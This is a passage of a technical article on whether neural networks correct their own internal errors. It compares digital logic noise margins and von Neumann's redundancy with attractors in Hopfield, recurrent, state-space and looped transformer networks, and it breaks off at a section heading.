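# Discrete attractors and internal error correction in neural networks

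## How digital circuits correct errors, and what the same would mean in a neural network

A neural network turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, then transforms that list through a series of layers to produce an answer. The intermediate lists, called activations, vary continuously, so small errors can enter and grow. Internal error correction is any process by which later layers undo small errors from earlier ones. Voltages in digital circuits can also pick up small errors, so engineers design every gate to take in a slightly wrong voltage and put out a nearly right one. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have looked for something similar in activations. One candidate is discrete attractors, a limited set of states towards which nearby states move.

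Whether a trained network corrects its own errors affects how people can check what it does. An engineer can verify a processor as a machine of 0s and 1s, ignoring the exact voltages, because the circuits keep those voltages near their proper levels. If a network kept its activations near a limited set of states in the same way, people might be able to replace its continuous arithmetic with a simpler discrete description and check that. If it doesn't, such a description leaves out small differences that may matter several layers later. Nobody designs this kind of correction into a network, so if it exists, training produced it and researchers have to find it by experiment.

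### Noise margins and the transfer curve

The Texas Instruments datasheet *SN5400, SN54LS00, SN54S00, SN7400, SN74LS00, SN74S00* (1983) gives voltage limits for a common NAND gate in TTL (transistor-transistor logic), a long-standard family of 5-volt chips. The gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. An input of 2.0 V or more counts as a 1, and an input of 0.8 V or less counts as a 0. The limits for outputs are stricter, since a 1 must be at least 2.4 V and a 0 at most 0.4 V. The range between 0.8 V and 2.0 V is a forbidden zone, where the manufacturer doesn't guarantee the gate's behaviour.

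The gap between the output limit and the input limit is the noise margin, which is how far a signal can drift from its proper level before the next stage may misread it. Here it is 0.4 V in each direction. Shelton (2015) lists the same figures for standard TTL, and wider margins of 1.4 V and 0.9 V for high-speed CMOS, another logic family. If a gate outputs the weakest permitted 1, at 2.4 V, and interference on the wire lowers it by 0.3 V, the next gate receives 2.1 V, which is still a valid 1.

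The next gate doesn't pass on the 0.3 V loss. Texas Instruments specifies that an input of 2.0 V, the lowest permitted for a 1, gives an output of at most 0.4 V, and an input of 0.8 V, the highest permitted for a 0, gives at least 2.4 V. So the weakened 1 produces a proper 0. This is restoration, a processing step that returns a drifted signal closer to its proper level. In *Regenerative Property*, Li (2025) writes that gates should leave the signal "better" than they found it.

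The gate's transfer curve, which plots output voltage against input voltage, shows how this works. Near the two levels the curve is almost flat, so a change of a few tenths of a volt at the input barely moves the output. Between them it is steep. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) derives the steep part from the margins. In TTL, as the input rises 1.2 V, from 0.8 V to 2.0 V, the output has to change by at least 2.0 V, so the average slope there has a magnitude of at least 1.67. The curve can't be that steep everywhere, because outputs have to fit in the same voltage range as inputs, so it must bend. This rules out circuits made only of resistors, capacitors and inductors, which are all linear.

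A gate that gives the right output for inputs of exactly 0 and 1 can still let a signal decay. Li gives students a gate with the formula 1 − AB, which is a perfect NAND when A and B are exactly 0 or 1. Suppose six of these gates are chained, and each takes the previous output and a fresh input of 0.95 where 1 was meant. Even though every gate computes its formula exactly, the outputs are 0.10, 0.91, 0.14, 0.87, 0.17, 0.83, instead of the 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 that perfect inputs would give.

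### A hundred stages

To show what happens without error correction, MIT OpenCourseWare describes an analogue system that passes a picture, encoded as a varying voltage, through a series of blocks that copy or invert it. The picture should come out unchanged, but in practice it comes out blurred because each block adds a small error.

If each of 100 such stages shifts the voltage by 10 millivolts in the same direction, the last output is off by 1 volt. If the shifts are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.1 volts. In a chain of 100 TTL gates, shifts of 10 or even 300 millivolts on each wire don't accumulate, and the hundredth output meets the same voltage limits as the first.

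Analogue stages that relay a picture can't correct a slightly wrong voltage, because it is also the correct voltage for a slightly different picture. Digital signalling treats only a few of the available voltages as valid, so a later stage can detect when one has drifted. A neural network would have the same problem as the analogue stages if it used the whole continuous range of an activation to carry information, because it would have no fixed level to correct towards.

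Restoration has a hard limit too. If noise pulls a 1 down to 0.7 V, the next gate treats it as a 0 and passes on a clean, wrong signal with no trace of the accident. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, worked out what such flips do to a simple memory loop. If each cycle flips the stored bit with probability ε, the chance p that the bit is still right after s cycles obeys

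p(s) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)^s · (p(0) − ½).

If each cycle flips a bit with probability ε = 0.5%, a bit that starts out correct has only a 68% chance of being correct after 100 cycles. Keeping signal levels clean doesn't correct these errors, because a wrong bit also has a valid level.

### Redundancy is a different remedy

Von Neumann's answer to flips was redundancy: run several copies of a computation and take the majority. Say each of three copies errs independently with probability η, and the voting component itself fails with probability ε. The result is then wrong with probability

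η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If each copy errs 10% of the time and the voter errs 1% of the time, one round of voting reduces the error to 3.7%. Further rounds reduce it to 1.4% and then 1.1%, but never below the voter's own 1%. Once the voter's error rate ε reaches one sixth, repeated voting pushes the output's error up towards 50%. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (Oestereich and Galvão, 2018) reviews later proofs that one sixth is the exact limit for three-input gates. Its formula gives a limit of about 23% for five-input gates. Lyons analysed computers built this way, with three identical modules feeding one voting circuit. A module could be anything from a single gate to a whole machine.

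Von Neumann calculated that tripling everything at every step makes the hardware grow threefold with each additional step of depth, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 components. This is impractical, so he replaced each wire with a bundle of N parallel lines. A bundle represents a 1 when at least 93% of its lines are active and a 0 when at most 7% are. With components that fail 0.5% of the time, demanding applications need bundles of roughly 20,000 lines.

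Ordinary computation degrades the signal, because when two input bundles agree against a third, the output bundle can carry roughly the combined errors of the two that agree. Von Neumann therefore added a "restoring organ", which takes random triples of lines from one bundle and outputs each triple's majority value. If a fraction α of the lines is active going in, the fraction 3α² − 2α³ is active coming out. Starting from 20%, repeated passes give 10.4%, 3.0% and 0.3%; starting from 80%, they give 89.6%, 97.0% and 99.7%. Like the transfer curve of a logic gate, this function is flat at 0 and 1 and steep in the middle, where its slope is 1.5. The lines also have to be shuffled between stages, because taking a majority helps only while the errors on its inputs are independent.

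So his design contains both remedies, and an experimenter can easily mistake one for the other. If three parts of a network hold the same fact, the network will survive the loss of one even though nothing restores a disturbed state.

Two of von Neumann's side remarks are also relevant to neural networks. The first is that restoring a signal to a single level destroys information, because a system with only one stable state has no memory. The second is that a system can have more than two levels. A system whose transfer curve is shaped like a staircase has many stable levels and can hold a nearly continuous quantity to a chosen precision.

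He also considered doing without restoration. If the fraction of active lines represents a number, 20,000 lines make each operation accurate to about 1%, and after a moderate number of operations the result is mostly noise. But he estimated that the path from sense organ to muscle crosses perhaps ten nerve junctions, few enough for analogue signals to survive. Language models typically have between about a dozen and a hundred layers, so depth alone doesn't settle whether they need restoration. Sarpeshkar argues in *Analog Versus Digital* that a mixture of analogue and digital computation uses resources most efficiently. A trained network could well be such a mixture, with some quantities held at discrete levels and others free to vary continuously.

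### What a transformer does with a signal

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps for each token a running vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, by adding to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts work from a rescaled copy of the stream and add their result back to it. If x is the stream before a layer and g(x) is everything the layer adds, the stream afterwards is

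x_new = x + g(x).

Adding a layer's output to its input makes restoration harder than it is in a circuit. A logic gate draws a fresh output voltage from the power supply, so an error in its input does not carry over to its output. The residual stream carries errors forward by default. If x shifts by a small vector δ, x_new shifts by δ plus whatever change δ causes in g. For the error to shrink, that change has to point at least partly against δ. A transformer layer can therefore restore a state only by subtracting the error, which it would have to learn to do in training.

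Researchers usually describe the contents of the stream in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in activation space, so a state is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. They trained very small networks to compress many features into few dimensions and then recover them. When most features were absent most of the time, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by using directions that were not quite perpendicular to one another, an arrangement called superposition.

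Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, meaning that an active feature produces a false signal on another feature's readout. If two directions of length 1 overlap by 0.1, a feature present at strength 1 registers as 0.1 on its neighbour. Elhage and colleagues found that the nonlinear step was essential. Their networks ended in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and a negative offset before it can remove small false signals. With an offset of −0.1, the false 0.1 becomes 0 and a true 1 becomes 0.9. A logic gate's transfer curve is flat at both ends, but this one is flat only at the bottom. It removes small errors when a feature is "off", but above the threshold it is a straight line, so an error in how strongly a feature is "on" passes through at full size.

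Nobody knows a real model's feature directions in advance, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find them. An SAE is an auxiliary network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The part of the activation that the sum misses may affect the model's output.

Researchers study what a state does by interfering with it. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with one from another input, to show what depended on it. Patching copies an activation from a run on one text into a run on another to test whether the answer changes to match. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. All three move activations away from their normal values, which makes them the nearest equivalent to injecting noise on a wire. These changes can be much larger than any that occur in ordinary use, and TTL gates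 also fail when the noise exceeds their margin.

### Four tests for the evidence

A claim that a network corrects errors can mean several things. Let h be the residual stream at some layer, h + δ that state after a disturbance, and F the computation from that layer to a later one.

- Insensitivity: the network's final output barely changes when h + δ replaces h.
- Contraction: the disturbed state returns towards the course of the undisturbed one, so that F(h + δ) is closer to F(h) than h + δ was to h.
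- Discreteness: states from many different inputs gather around a few resting states, with little in between.
- Selectivity: the layers remove noise and let signal of the same size pass.

A TTL gate passes all four as long as its inputs stay out of the forbidden zone. Other systems pass only some. For example, a network's output may not depend on a certain direction in the stream. The output is then insensitive to disturbances along that direction, but the network doesn't contract them, so they persist at full size. Conversely, a stage that halves every number contracts all differences, but if an amplifier with a gain of 100 follows it, a disturbance of 1 reaches the output as 50.

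The halving stage also fails the last two tests. It has no separate levels, and it shrinks the signal as much as the noise, so states become no easier to tell apart. Repeating it enough times brings every state to zero, which makes it von Neumann's system without a memory. Contraction alone is therefore weak evidence of error correction.

A system can be discrete without being robust. A device with one sharp threshold outputs only two voltages, but when the input is right at the threshold, the slightest noise determines which one. MIT OpenCourseWare rejects this scheme as a basis for digital signalling, and this problem is the reason for the forbidden zone. Selectivity, in turn, doesn't require discreteness. Suppose a network stored the time of day as a position on a circle in a space of many dimensions. Layers that pushed stray states back onto the circle would remove most random noise and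 still preserve every possible time, but they wouldn't correct an error along the circle, because the result would be another valid time. Selectivity doesn't require contraction either, since a stage that doubles the noise but multiplies the signal by ten improves the signal-to-noise ratio.

Insensitivity is the easiest of the four to measure because it requires only the network's output. Selectivity is the hardest, because an experimenter must know which changes in the network's state are signal before judging whether the network responds differently to them than to noise.

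### Two senses of "attractor"

In mathematics, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which nearby states return when the same function f is applied repeatedly. Its basin is the set of starting states that end up there. Von Neumann's restoring organ fits this definition exactly. Under repeated use, 0 and 1 are attractors, and the halfway mark divides their basins. Hopfield networks, which store memories as resting states, are the classic neural example. A chain of identical logic gates also fits, with position along the chain in place of time, so restoration needs no physical loop. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes give rules for combining such gates that forbid loops.

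An ordinary transformer applies a finite number of different layers once each, so no single f repeats, and a state has no further steps in which to settle after the last layer. Li also points out that a family of gates works only if the same voltage limits hold for every gate in it, whereas the twentieth layer of a transformer need not keep the resting states of the nineteenth. A language model does loop when it writes, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input. But the loop includes a discrete step outside the layers, where one token is chosen from a fixed vocabulary, so it is little evidence of whether the activations inside the layers have discrete levels of their own.

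Researchers generally use "attractor" and "basin" more loosely for transformers, to mean a region of states at one layer whose points end up closer together at a later layer. The whole group may move a long way between the two layers.

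## Attractors and finite-state machines in recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network repeatedly applies the same update to a list of numbers called the hidden state, so it can have attractors in the strict mathematical sense. Each update computes the next hidden state from the current one and, usually, the next piece of input. If training can produce restoration at all, it should be easiest to find in recurrent networks.

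### Hopfield's network

The physicist John Hopfield (1982), in *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities*, described a network that recovers a whole memory from part of it and listed error correction among its properties. In the usual textbook version, each of N units has a value s of either +1 or −1. A weight w_ij connects units i and j. It is the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. An update picks one unit and adds up the values of the others, multiplied by their weights:

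u_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j.

Unit i becomes +1 if u_i is positive, becomes −1 if u_i is negative, and keeps its value if u_i is zero. The network then picks another unit and repeats the update. To store a pattern ξ, the designer sets each weight to w_ij = ξ_i ξ_j, which is positive between units that agree in the pattern and negative between units that differ. To store several patterns, the designer adds up the weights that each pattern gives for each pair of units.

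The network always comes to rest, because every change lowers a quantity called the energy:

E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij s_i s_j.

When unit i changes by Δs_i and the others stay fixed, the energy changes by −u_i Δs_i. The update rule only moves a unit towards the sign of u_i, so each flip lowers the energy by 2|u_i|. Since there are only 2^N possible states, the flips must eventually stop. This argument depends on symmetric weights and on updating one unit at a time. If all units update at once, the network can alternate between two states forever.

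Suppose six units store the single pattern (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1), which has an energy of −15. Flipping the third unit gives (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, −1), with an energy of −5. When the third unit updates, the other five all push it towards +1, so its input u_3 is +5. It flips back, and the energy returns to −15. If a different unit updates first, four of its inputs support its current value and one opposes it, so it doesn't change.

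The network also recovers the pattern after two flips. After three, the result depends on which unit updates first, and after four or more the network settles in the exact opposite pattern, which has the same energy as the original. So the noise margin is two of the six units. Beyond that, the network can settle in the wrong state, just as a logic gate can output the wrong level when its input is too noisy.

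Storing more patterns narrows the margin, because the patterns interfere with one another. In a network of N units storing P random patterns, each unit receives a push of about N from the pattern being recalled and a random push of about √(PN) from the rest. With 1,000 units and 140 patterns, these pushes are about 1,000 and 374, so the net push is in the wrong direction for about 0.4% of units. When those units flip, they add to the errors on other units. Above about 0.14 patterns per unit, the errors spread until the network no longer recalls the pattern. Superposition involves the same trade-off between capacity and interference.

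### Finding fixed points in a trained network

Hopfield's weights come from a formula that starts with a list of patterns. A network trained on a task has no such list, so researchers have to search for its resting states. David Sussillo and Omri Barak published the standard method in 2013. If one update is h_new = F(h, x), where h is the hidden state and x the input, then a fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant, usually at zero. The method measures the speed of a state, meaning how far one update moves it:

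q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖².

It then adjusts h by gradient descent, with the weights held constant, until q is almost zero. Researchers repeat this from many starting states that the network visits in normal use. The search also finds unstable fixed points, which the network would move away from if it ran forward.

Linearising the update near a fixed point approximates it by a matrix J, the Jacobian. A small error e becomes Je after one update. Along each eigenvector of J, the update multiplies the error by the corresponding eigenvalue λ, so the error shrinks if |λ| is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and persists if it is close to 1.

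A network with one unit and the update h_new = tanh(2h) has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.96. At 0 the slope is 2, so small errors double with each update. At ±0.96 the slope is 0.17, so small errors shrink to about a sixth. The two outer points are attractors, and 0 is the boundary between their basins. The unit can therefore hold one bit and correct small errors in it.

### Why noise calls for separate regions

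A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can track whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite-state machine can determine whether any given string belongs to it.

Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the smallest machine that can perform it. The online textbook chapter *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* describes this geometrically: if the computation is robust, each state of the machine has its own closed region of hidden states, and these regions don't overlap and have non-empty interiors. In a machine that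 tracks whether the number of 1s is even or odd, for example, reading a 1 must take every hidden state in the "even" region far enough into the "odd" region that noise can't push it out. Hidden states may move around within a region, so the theorem doesn't require each region to shrink to a point.

Casey also concluded that a noisy recurrent network can do no more than a finite-state machine, assuming that noise moves the hidden state by at most a fixed distance and that the output is always correct. This is because noise must never bring two input histories to the same hidden state if they require different outputs later. If noise can move a state anywhere within a distance ε, each such history needs at least a separate ball of radius ε, and a bounded space can hold only finitely many such balls.

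Casey's original proof relied on the false claim that a bounded space can't contain infinitely many separate regions of nonzero size. Maass and Orponen gave a counterexample in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1997; expanded journal version 1998). The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are all separate, and infinitely many of them fit between 0 and 1. Casey repaired the proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

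Maass and Orponen proved that even the smallest amount of noise limits a recurrent network to recognising regular languages. The theorem requires the hidden states to lie in a bounded space and the noise to spread each state over a range of nearby values with a reasonably smooth probability density. The update can be almost any function, and the network can make mistakes as long as it is right with a probability of at least ½ + ρ for some fixed ρ above zero. Without noise, the network could in theory do much more, since a single number with unlimited digits can hold an unlimited memory. Conversely, they proved that for every regular language over a two-symbol alphabet, some recurrent network recognises it perfectly as long as the noise stays below a certain size.

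That limit on the size of the noise is essential. Gaussian noise is usually small but can move a state any distance. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that under such noise no recurrent network can recognise the strings that begin with 0, although this requires remembering only one bit. At every step, noise has at least some probability c of erasing the difference between two histories. After r steps, at most (1 − c)^r of the difference remains, which tends to zero. Von Neumann's memory loop loses its bit in the same way. But c can be tiny. If the noise margin is ten standard deviations wide, noise crosses it about once in 10^23 steps, so the theorem matters little for a text of a few thousand words.

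All these results concern what a network must be like to be reliable over inputs of any length. A network trained on short inputs, with rounding error as its only noise, could do well without separate regions, so experiments are needed to find out whether training produces them.

### Extracting automata from trained networks

If a network keeps its hidden states in separate regions, researchers should be able to recover a finite-state machine (or automaton) from it. Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles tried this in 1996 by dividing the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes. Starting from the initial state, they fed in every symbol, recorded which box the network moved to, and continued from there. Each box became a state of the automaton.

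The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of units. Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 hidden units, which give 256 boxes at q = 2, but 50 units give about 10^15. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran this method for 1,000 seconds on larger networks. The extracted automata often had more than 60,000 states and still had no transitions recorded for most long strings. Where they gave an answer, they often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues noted that this agreement could be because the boxes were so small that each hidden state they explored had its own box.

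Weiss and colleagues' own method uses L*, an algorithm that builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, which they answered by running the trained network on the string. The second is whether a candidate automaton is correct, which is much harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to check. They therefore compared the candidate with a second, rough automaton, made by dividing the network's hidden states into a few regions. When the two classified a string differently, they ran the network on it. If the candidate was wrong, L* used the string to revise it. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions in two. The process ends when the two automata accept the same strings, although this doesn't guarantee that either matches the network on every string.

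The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages, in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on randomly generated automata, and in 36 of 54 experiments the method recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. One set of these experiments trained one type of network, with up to 500 units per layer, on 10-state automata. The extracted automata usually had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the network on 99.9% of strings of 1,000 symbols. This agreement on long strings is indirect evidence of restoration, because different strings that lead to the same automaton state usually leave slightly different hidden states, and those differences could build up over 1,000 steps if the network never reduced them.

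The method failed on networks that had learned messier patterns. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds the method found that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds it still had not produced a usable automaton, and a 134-state candidate did little better than chance on the training strings. Two other networks had learned to recognise balanced parentheses, which no finite-state machine can do at unlimited depth. The extracted automata handled parentheses nested up to 8 deep, although the training examples went to 11. The method also found an unbalanced string that one of these two networks accepted.

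Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that a finite-state description can also be an illusion. Kolen ran a three-unit network whose output was A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. A thousand starting states, all within 0.01 of one another, gave different outputs by the seventh step and had spread across the whole attractor by the fiftieth. However finely a researcher divides such a state space, states that start in the same region eventually diverge. An attractor corrects errors only if nearby states on it also stay close together. Kolen's network has an attractor in the sense that its states never leave a certain set, but errors grow within that set.

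Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer who records only whether the dot is on the left or the right gets sequences with a simpler kind of grammar than an observer who divides the circle into three regions. The wheel is the same in both cases, so the apparent rules come partly from the choice of regions. Casey's theorem resolves this problem only for robust networks, because their regions follow from the computation itself.

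This objection applies less to Weiss and colleagues' method, because every state in the final automaton reflects a difference in how the network classifies real strings. But for the same reason, the method mostly tests outputs. A matching automaton shows that the network's answers follow discrete rules, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether hidden states return after being disturbed.

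Some recurrent networks do not work by moving between resting regions. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe networks that learn languages no finite-state machine can process. These networks use the way activations move before they settle. In *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, Das and Mozer considered continuous hidden states a poor match for finite-state machines, so they built a network that sorts its hidden states into clusters during training. More recently, researchers have converted some small recurrent networks into short computer programs.

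### Line attractors

Some tasks need a memory that varies continuously. To judge whether a review is positive, for example, a network can keep a running total of the evidence. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four types of recurrent network on film and business reviews and applied the fixed-point method. In each network they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve, which ran in the direction that the network's output layer reads. A curve of such points is called a line attractor.

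Words such as "amazing" push the hidden state towards one end and words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, while neutral words barely move it. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started a network from a randomly chosen state that it had visited before and gave it no input, the hidden state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

Linearising the update of a network trained on Yelp reviews showed that a change in its state along the slowest direction faded over about 1,000 words, changes along the next two directions over about 100, and changes in all other directions faster. Over an average review of about 175 words, 84% of a change along the slowest direction survives, compared with 17% along the next two. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) reports the same structure in a network trained on an artificial sentiment task, with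 one eigenvalue very close to 1 at each fixed point.

So these networks correct errors across the line but not along it. An error along the line has the same effect as a slightly positive or negative word. If each word adds an independent random error of size 1, the typical total after 175 words is about 13. A sentiment classifier can tolerate these errors because its answer depends only on which half of the line the state ends on, and the evidence in most reviews adds up faster than random errors do. In terms of the four tests, the network contracts errors in most directions but has no discrete levels in the direction that carries the answer.

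The network also removes correct information. In the artificial task, "not" reverses the meaning of the next four words and "extremely" strengthens the next word. The 2020 study found short-lived directions in the hidden state that match these effects. When a change in such a direction fades, the network is clearing information it no longer needs.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the attractors for N categories form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

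### State tracking in newer recurrent models

Interest in recurrent networks has revived because some newer designs process long texts with less computation than transformers. Many of them, including state-space models such as Mamba, use an affine update, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a vector. The matrix and vector can depend on the input but not on the hidden state. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that an affine model can't correct errors between the discrete states it tracks.

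The proof considers an input that should leave every state as it was. In the task of tracking odd and even, reading two 1s is such an input. Suppose the network represents "even" by the hidden state c_0 and "odd" by c_1. Since the combined update is affine, it has the form F(h) = Ah + b, and it must return both c_0 and c_1 to where they were. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

A(c_1 − c_0) = c_1 − c_0.

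So A leaves the difference between the two states unchanged, along with any error δ in that direction. In one dimension, with states at 0 and 1, the update is a straight line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1. A curve, like a logic gate's, can pass through both points and be nearly flat at each.

An affine model can still work for a while. If the separation between two states is 1 and each step adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the error reaches half the separation after 500 steps. Chung and colleagues tested this on three tasks: tracking odd and even, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects as the input rearranges them. They trained models on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest sequences on which each model's best run was at least 90% accurate, with one layer and then with two. "Fail" means that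 training didn't succeed even at 60 steps.

| Model | Update | Odd or even | Modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | fail / 60 | fail / 60 | fail / fail |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | fail / 60 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh RNN | nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
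| State-gated RNN | nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Affine models can score high on odd and even without correcting errors. An affine update can swap the two states by reflecting the hidden state about their midpoint. Each swap flips the sign of any error, so +0.1 becomes −0.1 and then +0.1 again. The error never shrinks, but with only two states it can stay harmless for a long time.

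Chung and colleagues also tested restoration directly by adding a small random disturbance to the hidden state at step 20 and comparing the result with an undisturbed run on the same input. In the two nonlinear networks, the difference between the runs shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. It also shrank in the three Mamba models, but only because their updates shrink everything in the hidden state, including the signal. In the token-gated network, the disturbance grew, but the one-layer model still tracked the order of three objects for 500 steps because the separation between its states grew too.

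A better predictor of failure was the ratio of the spread among hidden states for the same answer to the distance between the two nearest answers. Among affine models tracking three objects, the step at which this ratio passed one half correlated strongly with the length at which accuracy failed (r = 0.87). The median ratio at failure was 0.97, meaning the spread was about as large as the distance.

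Several simple nonlinear functions were enough for error correction. Networks using tanh, ReLU, or the maximum or minimum of two values all reached 1,000 steps on the task with three objects. Networks whose only nonlinear step was to rescale the whole hidden state failed, probably because rescaling has nearly the same effect on every direction that separates the answers. The successful nonlinear networks kept the answer at discrete levels but let hidden states for the same answer vary, mostly in directions that didn't separate one answer from another.

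These were small networks on artificial tasks. The nonlinear updates also prevent the parallel computation that makes affine models efficient. Chung and colleagues suggest combining affine layers with attention or nonlinear layers. Their analysis doesn't cover ordinary transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state. Looped transformers, however, do repeat an update, because they apply the same layers several times.

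## Fixed points across layers: networks that reuse a layer, and the theory of self-attention

A looped network passes its state through the same block of layers many times. It usually has the whole input from the start, and each pass changes the state a little. One pass computes h_new = F(h, x), where h is the state and x is the input, which stays constant. Depth therefore corresponds to time in a recurrent network, and the term "attractor" applies in its strict sense.

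### Keeping a solution once found

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained looped networks to find the path through 9 × 9 mazes, using at most 30 passes through the repeated block. In one design, called recall, the block receives a copy of the maze on every pass. They also trained the networks to continue from half-finished solutions. The best networks with recall solved about 97% of 59 × 59 mazes, and solved an 801 × 801 maze after 20,000 passes. Networks without recall failed on large mazes. Even on 13 × 13 mazes, their accuracy collapsed when they ran for too long, and the change in their states grew from one pass to the next.

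Bansal and colleagues then disturbed the state while the networks worked on 13 × 13 mazes. Networks with recall still found the path after random noise was added at the first pass. After 50 passes, when the network had already solved the maze, they replaced its whole state with zeros, and it solved the maze again. When they swapped in the state from a different maze, the network returned to the solution of the maze it was receiving as input.

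These disturbances were larger than any logic gate could survive, but the experimenters left the copy of the maze intact, so the network could recompute the answer instead of repairing a stored one. The input supplies the memory that von Neumann's system with one stable state lacked, so the network needs only one resting state for each maze.

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, tested whether this kind of settling is associated with correct answers. They called a network path independent if its long-run behaviour on an input doesn't depend on the starting state. The rule x_new = (x + 1)/2 is path independent because it leads to 1 from any starting value, whereas x_new = x + 1 is not. To measure this, they ran a network on an input from its usual starting state, then ran it on the same input from the final state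 it had reached on a different input, and computed the cosine similarity of the two results. A score of 1 means that the two final states point in the same direction.

They also searched for the most harmful starting states. On 13 × 13 mazes, the accuracy of a network that scored 0.32 fell from 87% from its usual start to 0% from the harmful ones, while a network that scored 1.00 stayed at 100%. To test whether path independence caused the accuracy, they retrained 12 networks on a task of tracking odd and even. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both path independence and accuracy on longer inputs, while penalizing path independence lowered both.

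A network can be path independent without converging to a fixed point. One maze network ended in a repeating cycle of states and was still 99.98% accurate. For the answer to be reliable, different starting states have to lead to the same cycle, and every state in the cycle has to give the same output.

### Looped language models

Huginn, the language model described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), gives each token a random starting state and passes that state repeatedly through the same layers. The states of many tokens approached a fixed point, although training didn't directly reward this. But in a question about a 3-egg omelette, the state for "3" went into an orbit, and in another prompt the state for "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction. Different random starts led to the same kind of path, though only a handful of examples support this.

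*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 256 school maths questions, using the state after 128 passes as an approximate fixed point. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use a loop all approached it quickly, and orbits were rare. Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer of the block had its own fixed point, so the residual stream went through the same series of states on every pass. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that tokens in Huginn settle at different depths, and that a later token can settle before an earlier one.

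Blayney and colleagues traced much of this stability to input injection, which is the same idea as recall. It mixes the residual stream with a fresh copy of the input before each pass, and in some of these models the update then has the form

x_new = Ax + Be + R,

where e is the input, A and B are matrices, and R is everything nonlinear. Ignoring R, errors die out if the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Without injection A is the identity matrix, so errors persist at full size. In three trained models converted to use loops, the spectral radius was between 0.45 and 0.52. At 0.48, an error along the slowest direction would shrink to less than 0.1% of its size in ten passes, if R had no effect.

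But most of the untrained networks they tested also settled once they had input injection. Settling is therefore partly a consequence of the design, and is weak evidence that training taught the layers to tell errors from information. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), it is also unclear whether the orbits help the computation or are just leftover motion that fades slowly.

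### Wrong answers as resting points

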